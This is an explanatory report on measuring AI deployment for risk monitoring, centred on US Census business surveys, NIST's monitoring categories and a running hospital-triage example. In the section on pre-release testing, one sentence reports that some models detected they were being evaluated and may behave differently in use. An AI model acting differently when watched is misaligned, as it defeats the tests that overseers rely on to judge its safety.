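# Measuring real-world AI deployment for risk monitoring

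## What is measured when AI deployment is measured

AI deployment is the use of AI systems in everyday life and work, as distinct from their development. Measuring it means finding out who uses the systems, for which tasks, in which sectors and how heavily. Statistical agencies survey firms about their use of AI, AI companies count and categorise the requests users send to their products, and volunteers and international organisations collect reports of harm caused by AI systems. Much of this work began as economic research, but governments can also use it to notice dangerous patterns of use while there is still time to act.

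*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early and detailed case for governments to measure and monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes (video altered by AI) had spread before governments knew enough to respond, and that the usual remedy of convening experts was too slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to reveal changes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 Gender Shades project was a single audit, which showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously.

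Much of their programme concerned research, including publication counts, benchmark scores and the computing power behind new models, but some of the pilot projects they suggested dealt with deployment. A government could track the use of AI for economically important tasks, follow adoption or spending by sector, and keep a national record of concrete harms. Without such a scheme, they predicted, companies would deploy technology whose harms fell on others, surprised lawmakers would legislate in a hurry, and industry would fund measurement that suited its commercial interests. They also acknowledged that their idea might fail if a government set up a measurement body that never connected with the people who make decisions.

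According to a footnote in their paper, governments would examine only what is commercially available and would seek no more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. An ordinary customer can test a product but cannot learn how many other people use it or what they ask it to do.

### Five quantities under one name

"AI use" can refer to at least five different things. Suppose a group of six hospitals buys an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting such a tool in 2025. According to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, the software takes a patient's vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses their stated complaint and recommends one of four urgency levels to the nurse.

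Adoption is a binary measure of whether a firm or worker uses AI at all. The hospital group becomes an adopter on the day it first uses the tool. The adoption rate is the share of firms, or of workers, that report any AI use in a stated period. The weighting matters a lot, because a firm-weighted rate counts the group once, the same as a dental practice with four staff, while an employment-weighted rate counts it in proportion to its thousands of employees, including the cooks and porters who never use the tool.

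Intensity is how much adopters use AI, in hours, tasks, spending or volume of model output. An adoption rate reveals little about it, since the hospital group would count as an adopter whether it ran the tool on every arrival at all six sites or only on night shifts at one of them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one use reported, on average, 9.4 of the 16 uses on the questionnaire. This count measures breadth, although it is sometimes taken for intensity. A hospital that consults a tool ten times a day ticks the same box as one that consults it a thousand times. The questionnaire had no separate box for triage, so the hospital group would probably have ticked "clinical decision support", as 54% of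 hospitals did.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's adoption or use, or that of one capability, across firms, sectors, places or users over time. For the triage tool, it would be the spread from one emergency department to six, and then to other hospital groups. Speed matters most for early warning, and it is easy to misjudge. Richwine and colleagues compare their 2025 figure for generative AI (systems that produce new text or images), 77% of hospitals, with 32% a year earlier. Judging by its title, the earlier study covered only generative AI integrated with electronic health records. On that narrower definition the 2025 figure is 61%, so the share nearly doubled, which is still very fast. The route of the spread is also visible. Other characteristics being equal, hospitals with a records system from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted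 generative AI.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For the hospitals, it might be the number of patients whose place in the queue depends on the tool's recommendation. Exposure can change separately from intensity. If the group also uses its AI for billing codes, output may multiply while the number of patients at risk from bad triage stays the same. Labour economists also use "exposure" to mean an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do, which this report always calls "occupational exposure".

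Finally, harm means what happens to people, such as a patient with heart failure waiting three hours because an AI tool ranked the case too low. Error rates can differ greatly from rates of harm, though the two are often confused. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 invented cases, each in 16 variants, and found that it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. That is a serious fault, but it harmed no one because the patients were invented. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies of such tools, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. This is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because a study of a few hundred patients can easily miss a rare death.

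An incident count is even less direct, since it covers only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts don't separate how readily people report, how much the system is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. If the hospital group files twice as many incident reports this year, the tool may have got worse, it may have reached twice as many patients, or the group may have introduced a simpler reporting form.

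### Who holds the information

No single organisation can observe all five quantities. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains why by describing the supply chain. A model developer trains the model. A model host runs it on servers and gives other companies access. An application developer builds the product, and users are at the end of the chain. One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, which it develops, hosts and sells. Different companies may also fill them. For example, Mistral developed the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it on its cloud service.

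Suppose a medical software firm makes the triage tool using one company's large language model and runs it in another company's cloud. The software firm receives the usage data, the complaints entered and the urgency levels returned. The cloud company processes the same data and can measure the volume, but its customers expect confidentiality, so it may limit itself to anonymised analysis. The model's developer may learn almost nothing about the emergency department unless one of the others shares information. Only the hospitals know what happened to the patients, and they can't see data from other hospitals that use the tool. Contracts and privacy law help keep this information from being combined, since activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent.

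A hospital often gets AI tools through several routes at once. Of the US hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties, 61% had tools from the supplier of their records system and 29% had built some themselves. Richwine and colleagues take the self-built tools to be mostly adaptations of commercial models. Staff may also use a chatbot through a personal account, which their employer can't see. If a hospital group ran an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on its own machines, there would be no outside host, and anyone wanting usage data would have to approach every such operator separately.

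Stein and colleagues sort what a government might want to know into three kinds of information. Model integration and usage information covers which applications and industries use a model. Business surveys are one source, and the information helps measure adoption, diffusion and, if it includes volumes, intensity. Application usage information covers what people do with a product in context. It comes from logs, user feedback or field tests, and is the best way to measure exposure. Impact and incident information covers accidents, near misses and wider effects on society. It comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people or indicators such as employment.

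Stein and colleagues mainly want someone to connect the three. The US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations to a drug's effects on the whole population, and can then add a warning to the label or take the drug off the market. A comparable system for the triage tool would link a cluster of missed heart attacks to the model behind the tool, and from there to every other hospital that relies on it. To make such links possible, Stein and colleagues want governments to request specific data from companies, by agreement or under legal compulsion. That goes well beyond the ordinary customer's view that Whittlestone and Clark were content with, but it is hard to see how else the connection could be made.

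Data on AI deployment is limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed the same three kinds of information two years later. Researchers still had to piece together data on model integration from surveys, public registers and companies' voluntary reports. Practices for collecting application data were inconsistent and rarely standardised. Incident databases depended on voluntary contributions and could not easily exchange records.

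### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers and governments have put most of their effort into evaluations before release. Although these are not sufficient, they can expose a fault before anyone is hurt, and they allow controlled comparisons that a busy emergency department does not. In the ChatGPT Health test, for instance, the researchers could vary a single detail. They found that when family or friends in the story played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

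The same test cannot establish how often real relatives do this or what patients do with the advice. In a study by Judson and colleagues, included in the review of primary care tools, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Whether that was wise or reckless depends on how ill they were, which a laboratory test does not measure.

Tests can also misjudge a model. The same input can produce different outputs, so a model that passes a test may still fail later. Evaluators may underestimate a model by giving it less computing time or poorer tools than later users will. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Ziosi and colleagues make the more basic point that a capability test measures what a model can do, while risk also depends on who uses it, where, and with what safeguards.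 Even with perfect test results for the triage model, a government might not know how many hospitals use it.

### Monitoring a system and monitoring its spread

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough official account of observing AI after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues, who worked at the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 participants from across the AI supply chain. They sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below shows how each category applies to the triage tool.

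| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do its rankings get worse after a software update? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How many minutes a month is it offline? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often do nurses overrule it, and why? |
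| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a patient jump the queue by wording a complaint cleverly? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the supplier keep the records that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of patients now wait longer than before? |

The result is mostly a list of what is missing: trusted guidelines, agreed measures, and reasons for companies to share what they find. Human factors got relatively more attention in the workshop than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

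None of the six covers adoption or diffusion. To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues consider only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, and explicitly exclude measures of the wider AI ecosystem, such as adoption, economic trends and the diffusion of models. This boundary is reasonable for a technical document, but it leaves out issues that some of their own participants raised. One participant wanted to know who actually uses a system, such as children or doctors, because the stakes depend on the user. Another listed not knowing who uses which systems where as a difficulty.

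As a hypothetical example, if the triage tool misjudges one type of rare emergency once in every 20,000 arrivals, the hospital group, with 200,000 arrivals a year, would have ten such cases. That is fewer than two per hospital, and its doctors might well attribute each to bad luck. If fifty groups of that size use the same model, there are 500 cases a year. Each group could monitor its own system conscientiously, in all six categories, and still miss the pattern. To find it, someone would need to know that the groups share a model, which is a fact about diffusion, and compare their cases.

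## The US Census Bureau's two-weekly business survey

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the fastest official measure of AI's spread among American firms. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks firms about their revenue, staffing, hours, demand and prices. In September 2023 it added questions on whether the firm had used AI in the previous two weeks and whether it expected to in the next six months. The share answering yes to the first question is the adoption rate that economists most often quote for US businesses.

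### How the survey works

The sample consists of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks for a year. Answering takes about nine minutes. The sample excludes farms and businesses without employees.

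Most firms do not reply. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board, puts the average at about 20,000 responses a round in late 2025, or one firm in ten. The Bureau publishes the results quickly. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, firms filled in one round's questionnaire between 5 and 18 October 2026, and the Bureau published the results on 22 October. It breaks the results down by sector, state and firm size, and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas.

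The headline rate is firm-weighted, meaning each firm counts equally regardless of size, so it mainly describes small businesses. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of the workforce, by Allen's figures. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of the total and employ 56%. The national rate would barely change if every large hospital group in the country adopted AI in the same month.

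### Three wordings of one question

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked firms, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It gave examples of AI such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. The Bureau chose the narrow phrase "in producing goods or services" to count substantial uses and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November 2025 it replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the wording.

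Under the old wording, the rate rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The first round under the new wording gave 17%. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, attributes the jump to the change of wording, and a rough check supports this. The old rate grew by 3.9 percentage points in its last year, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth between September and November would explain less than one of the seven points. The Bureau also added a longer set of AI questions to the survey on the day it changed the wording, which might have prompted more firms to answer yes. But when it dropped those questions in February 2026, the rate dipped and then returned to its January level within six weeks.

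The effect differed greatly between sectors. Allen compares the two series and finds that the rate for professional, scientific and technical services rose by 10.6 points (47%), while the rate for manufacturing rose by 7.5 points (159%) from a much lower base. Presumably many manufacturers used AI in the office and not on the production line. Because the differences are so large, no single conversion factor can join the old series to the new one.

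The broader question captures more AI use, but a yes is now less informative about the risk. A hospital that used AI to rank emergency patients and one that used it only to write recruitment advertisements would both answer yes today. Under the old question, the first could answer yes because triage is part of the service it provides, but the second probably could not.

A break in the series also makes it hard to settle arguments about the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart based on the survey under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from around 14% in July to 12% in August. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for the same group under the new wording was about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The 2025 dip was not the start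 of a lasting decline, but nobody can extend the old series to find out whether it was real or noise.

The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time for political reasons. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. From the collection that began on 19 October, the survey asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The list of examples also changed, and now includes generative tools for marketing, product design or coding, virtual agents for customer service, and forecasting or pricing software. If the rate had moved, it would have been difficult to tell whether the new name or the new examples were responsible.

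The national rate moved little when the name changed. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the Bureau's figures, gives 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October, the last under the old name, followed by 24.2% and then 25.0% for the two weeks ending 1 November. Successive rounds go to different panels, so it is fairer to compare each round with the one twelve weeks earlier. On that basis, the first two rounds under the new name were up 2.4 and 2.6 points, while the four rounds before them were up between 2.1 and 3.2.

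However, businesses may have become less certain about whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that 13.9% of businesses had answered "do not know", compared with the 10–11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused any increase.

### Growth in 2026 and firms' own forecasts

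In the one stretch of nearly a year when the survey's wording stayed constant, the share of firms using AI grew steadily, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Most of the growth came after the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, found an increase among firms with at least 20 employees but no significant change among smaller ones. By October, AI use had also risen among the smaller firms, and about 23% of those with one to four employees used it.

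Individual rounds are a poor guide to the trend. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026, and someone looking only at those two rounds would have thought that firms were giving up AI. Sector figures vary more from round to round. In health care and social assistance, the rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in the last round before the Super Intelligence wording and fell by 3.0 in the next. Allen therefore averages four rounds at a time, which makes the figures steadier but slower to reflect a change.

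Sector figures can be useful over a longer period. In finance, reported use more than doubled in the year to September 2025, a rise of 9.3 points, and it kept growing while growth slowed in most of the other large sectors Allen examined. A financial supervisor who saw this would have had good reason to ask banks what they were using AI for, since the survey could not have shown that.

The second core question, about the next six months, might give earlier warning if firms can predict their own behaviour. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in July 2026, compared firms' forecasts with what they reported six months later. According to TechInformed's (2026) summary, firms were too optimistic at first. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. For a period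 after that, use grew faster than they had predicted. By the fourth quarter of 2025 their forecasts were close to the outcome. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

The working paper suggests that firms may have learned to judge where AI is useful to them, but confirming this would take a longer series. The forecasts also match actual use more closely for the country as a whole than for the sectors that adopt most. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how far their use would grow. The forecasts help with planning because they give about half a year's notice of roughly how many firms will use AI. They are much less useful for anticipating the spread of a new capability, because firms cannot plan to use something that no developer has released.

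### What firms do with AI

The Bureau occasionally adds a supplement to collect more detail. The first ran from December 2023 to February 2024. The second ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, long enough for all six panels to receive it once. About 117,000 businesses answered the second, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results at three levels: whether a firm uses AI, which of 15 business functions it uses AI in, and which tasks its workers use AI for.

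| Subject | Result of the 2025–26 supplement |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% (32% employment-weighted) |
| Firms that expect to within six months | 22% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% (41% employment-weighted) |
| Most common functions, among firms that use AI | Sales and marketing 52%, strategy and business development 45%, IT 41% |
| Most common worker tasks for generative AI | Writing or editing 85%, searching for information or technical help 50%, analysing documents 47% |
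| Narrow use | 57% of users have AI in three or fewer functions, and 65% limit it to three or fewer tasks |

Weighted by firm, 18% of businesses used AI. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, which includes workers who never use AI themselves but whose employers do. The second figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it.

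More surprisingly, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, but only 18% used it in a business function. At least 5% of all firms therefore had workers using AI when the business itself did not. In these firms, employees had found their own uses for AI without any formal decision by the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that some firms had adopted AI although no worker used it for a task, perhaps because it ran inside an automated system. The standard two-weekly question covers only business functions, so it can miss much of the informal use, which employers are also least likely to have checked for safety.

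Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. That fits the large jump in reported use in manufacturing when the question changed, and it is mildly reassuring, since a bad marketing text usually does less damage than a bad instruction to a machine. But the survey's functions are broad categories. "IT" could mean a chatbot that helps staff reset their passwords or an agent with permission to change the firm's security settings, and these carry very different risks.

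Of the firms that used AI, 66% said that it only augmented tasks, meaning that it helped workers do them. Including firms where AI also replaced tasks or created new ones, 91% reported some augmentation. Of the firms where AI replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Goldschlag cites lower percentages from the same research: 44% of AI-using firms augmented workers, 10% replaced tasks and 11% created new ones. The two sets of figures agree if the higher ones exclude firms that noticed no effect on tasks. In that case, roughly half of AI-using firms noticed no effect, which suggests that much of the use was still quite light.

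The supplement also included the question "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?" In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) compares the answers from the two supplements. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later, with more than three times as many firms using AI, the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. Information was the only sector in which fewer than 92% of firms reported no change.

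This is good evidence against large, widespread job losses by early 2026, but it does not rule out losses concentrated in a few places. The 2% is a share of firms, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs because of AI counts the same as a shop that let one assistant go. Bonney and colleagues also find that job cuts were more common where firms used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations around it. After controlling for those two factors, they find no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI in their tasks. These are correlations, and firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better commercially. Still, if AI does start to displace many workers, firms that have integrated it deeply are a sensible place to look first.

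Firms may also find the question harder to answer as time passes. Goldschlag points out that a business that adopts AI often makes other investments to go with it, and after a few years its managers may be unable to separate the effects of AI from those of the other investments. The best time to ask them is therefore during the transition.

### What the survey misses

A response rate of 10% does not by itself make the results wrong, because the Bureau weights the answers to match the country's mix of states, sectors and firm sizes. But weighting cannot correct for differences between firms that reply and similar firms that do not. The direction of any bias is unknown, since firms enthusiastic about AI might be keener to answer questions about it or might be too busy to reply. The response rate has also fallen from the average of 16% that the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI records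 for the rounds between September 2023 and February 2024.

The "do not know" answers make the adoption rate less certain than most reports of it suggest. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms said they used AI and 10–11% did not know. If none of the firms that did not know used AI, the true rate was 18%, and if all of them did, it was almost 29%. Allen considers "do not know" an appropriate answer for a respondent who lacks the information, and does not think it explains why other surveys give much higher rates. But the answer matters for risk monitoring, because a firm that doesn't know whether it uses AI is unlikely to be checking what the AI does.

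Other respondents may mistakenly answer no, because AI often comes inside specialised software whose users are unaware of it. Goldschlag lists this among the main difficulties of measuring AI. For example, a dental practice's booking system may predict which patients will miss their appointments, while the receptionist who fills in the questionnaire sees only a calendar. The survey could miss most AI of this kind, which can spread very fast because a supplier can switch it on for thousands of customers with one update.

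The survey's published figures also lack detail. Under a legal rule called statistical confidentiality, US statistical agencies may use a respondent's answers only for statistics and not against the respondent. The Bureau therefore withholds any figure that might reveal an individual firm's answers. By Goldschlag's count, about 28% of the figures in the state-level tables are missing for this reason. The tables could easily fail to show a harmful practice spreading in a small state, or in one industry within it.

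The gaps may widen because the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in June 2026. This method protects respondents by making small random changes to the published figures. Without it, statisticians may have to withhold sensitive figures. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objected that the ban overrode the agencies' technical expertise and left them fewer ways to protect confidential information. It is still unclear how much the ban will affect this survey.

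The survey's most serious limitation for risk monitoring is that neither its core questions nor its supplement covers which model a firm uses, how much the AI may do without a person's approval, or what has gone wrong. Suppose the fifty hospital groups from the earlier example all switched to the same faulty triage model in the same week. Most of them would already have been using AI for something, so they would have answered yes both before and after the switch, and the survey's figures would not show it.

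The Bureau could add such questions to a future supplement, and it showed in 2025 that it can revise the survey when the technology changes. But the questionnaire is meant to take only nine minutes, and the person who completes it may not know which company trained the model inside a piece of software. Firms might also hesitate to report failures, although confidentiality should help. The same confidentiality would prevent the Bureau from telling a regulator which firm had reported a dangerous failure, so the regulator could learn that a problem existed and roughly how common it was, but not where to intervene.

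### Two slower and more detailed surveys

The Bureau's Annual Business Survey is an older source on AI, and goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 firms depending on the year. Its longer form leaves room for detailed questions, which the Bureau tests thoroughly before use. The 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys included modules on AI or related technologies.

*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the 2018 survey of 850,000 firms to study five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%, and most very large firms reported some use. The breakdown by technology is valuable for assessing risk because an automated guided vehicle can injure people in a warehouse, a danger that voice recognition in a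 call centre doesn't pose. The two-weekly survey counts both as AI.

The annual survey can also record why firms adopt AI. The 2019 edition asked users about their motives between 2016 and 2018, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared the answers with what later happened in each industry. Common motives included improving quality, upgrading outdated processes and automating labour. In industries where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not decline significantly afterwards, so the stated motive was a poor predictor of the effect on labour. But the data were too coarse to support strong conclusions, and the paper covers AI from well before current models.

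This detail arrives late. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in autumn 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the newest official figures in this series covered a period when hardly any firm could have used it. They put AI use at about 6%, much the same as in 2018. By the time they were released, the two-weekly survey had been tracking the rise of generative AI for a year. The annual survey also does not include AI questions every time, so a technology that emerges between two AI modules can go unmeasured until the next one.

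The third source, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, replaced seven older annual surveys in 2023. Its 2025 edition is due to include a question on how much firms spend on AI, across a broad range of sectors. The answers would help measure how intensively firms use AI, which the other two sources mostly leave out. A firm that spends $10 million a year on AI is probably using far more of it than one that spends $200. The Bureau also collects part of the sample from individual workplaces, so Goldschlag expects the results to show where in the country the spending happens.

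The first figures on AI spending will come out in late 2027 if the Bureau keeps to the same pace. It published the second edition, which covered about 350,000 companies and described the economy of 2024, on 24 November 2026, as Newsroom America reported. Spending will also be an imperfect guide to how intensively firms use AI, because a free chatbot costs a firm nothing, and a hospital that gets its AI as part of a subscription to a records system may have no separate AI expense to report.

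## Why surveys of the same economy give different rates

At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey put AI use at 18% of US firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, 78% of the workforce worked for firms that used AI. UK estimates vary by a similar amount. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 9% of firms in 2023 and 49% in 2025, and its own figure is 71%.

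A government tracking the spread of a risky technology would plan very differently for 18% than for 78%. Allen compares the three US surveys and treats all of them as sound. They differ in whom they question, what they count as AI and how they add up the answers.

### Asking workers and asking executives

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey. They modelled it on the government's monthly household survey of employment, and have asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people usually answer. The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, don't count.

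The survey also covers how often people use these tools, a rough measure of intensity. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it daily. The 41% was almost ten points higher than a year before. The sample is large enough for a national rate but not for much detail. If 200 respondents work in a sector, the margin of error for that sector is about seven points either way.

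Other surveys of workers give quite different rates. Goldschlag cites 36% from a similar academic survey in December 2025 and 21% from the Pew Research Center the same year. Pew asked people how much of their work they did with AI, and someone who occasionally has a chatbot polish an email might well answer "none". The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of workers in a March 2026 household survey had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks, which included writing, coding and searching for technical help. Listing the tasks reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

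The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty since 2014. Its staff identify executives, confirm their identities by phone and add them to an online panel, which returns about 1,000 responses a month. About 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The bank does not pay them, which Yotzov and colleagues consider an advantage because paid online surveys of such groups can attract many impostors, up to 80% by one estimate.

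The survey first included questions on AI in November 2025, and 1,032 executives answered them. They chose from seven categories of technology: data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". A firm counted as a user if its executive ticked any of them.

Yotzov and colleagues call the resulting 78% a share of firms, as does Goldschlag. Allen describes it as employment-weighted and gives a rate of 69% when each firm in the sample counts equally.

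### The weighting, worked by hand

Part of the gap between 18% and 78% arises because the first figure is weighted by firm and the second by employment. To calculate the size of that part, the table combines Allen's shares of firms and employment in each size class with the Census adoption rates by size from Willison, averaged over the six rounds to early October 2026. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, the table uses the simple average of the four smallest classes, as Allen does.

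| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 23.0 | 34.2 |

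The last two columns show the adoption rate multiplied by the share of firms and by the share of employment. The largest firms add 22.9 points to the employment-weighted rate but only 0.4 points to the firm-weighted rate, because there are so few of them.

Weighting by employment therefore raises the rate from 23% to 34%. Fewer firms used AI earlier in the year. In early May, the U.S. Census Bureau reported a rate of 37% among the largest firms and 19.8% overall, and the same method gives an employment-weighted rate of about 31%. The Bureau's own figures for the winter of 2025–26 were 18% by firm and 32% by employment. The 32% is probably a little higher because the Bureau can weight each firm separately, while the table treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 alike.

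Reweighting these rates could not produce 78%, because a weighted average cannot be higher than its highest component, here 40.7%. The mix of firms in the executives' survey does not explain the gap either. By design, 27% of its respondents came from firms with at least 250 employees, which make up under 1% of all US firms. But if the firms in that sample had used AI at the Census rates for their size, about 30% would have reported using it, even at the higher rates of October 2026. In fact, 69% reported using it a year before that.

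Allen names differences in samples and units of analysis as the most important cause of the variation between the surveys. These differences matter, but based on the Bureau's figures, weighting appears to account for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the 18% and 78% rates.

### The rest of the gap

The definition of AI probably explains more of the difference. Under the seven categories, a bakery with a packing robot might count as an AI user even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot. The employment-weighted rate in the executives' survey falls from 78% to 54% when only text generation with large language models counts, so firms that reported only other technologies account for 24 points.

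Use by individual workers accounts for another part of the gap. The standard Census question is about business functions, whereas an executive might also count staff who draft letters with ChatGPT. In the Census supplement, the employment-weighted share of firms whose workers used AI in their tasks was 41%, nine points higher than the share that used it in a business function. The executives' figure of 54% is still 13 points higher. Weighting, the list of technologies and informal use could together explain about 47 of the 60 points, though this estimate is rough because the surveys differ in several ways and the causes overlap.

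Staff sometimes use AI without their employer's approval or knowledge, which could make workers report more AI use than their firms do. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of this hidden use, but it can't explain why executives report so much AI use, since they would not know about it. Allen therefore doubts that it is still a major cause of the differences, although it remains a problem for the organisations where it happens.

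Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what AI their firms use. The Census questionnaire may go to a junior employee who has never heard of a tool in another department. However, Goldschlag cites an analysis of Census respondents, from owners to administrative staff, which suggests that the respondent's role makes only a modest difference. In small firms, the owner or a top manager is more likely to fill in the form, yet only about 18% of those firms reported using AI in early 2026.

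Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, many companies worried about its security, so staff had reason to hide their use of it. More recently, investors and boards may expect chief executives to have an AI programme. The evidence for this bias is indirect. Executives in the four countries studied by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while US employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives may be repeating a fashionable story about efficiency, or they may simply know more about their firms' plans.

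The executives' other answers suggest that they did not exaggerate much. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives reported using AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% said they did not use it at all. If they had wanted to look modern, they would probably have claimed more. Yotzov and colleagues also show that data from the US and British panels have tracked national output and employment well for about ten years. This is good evidence that the panels represent the economy, but it does not test the accuracy of the executives' answers about AI.

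The Census figures also seem too low. In the worker survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI. In the Census survey, the employment-weighted share of firms whose workers used AI was also 41%. The Census figure counts every employee of a firm where anyone uses AI, so the two could be equal only if everyone in those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The surveys cover slightly different groups, since the Census survey is limited to businesses with employees, but the firm figure should still be well above the worker figure.

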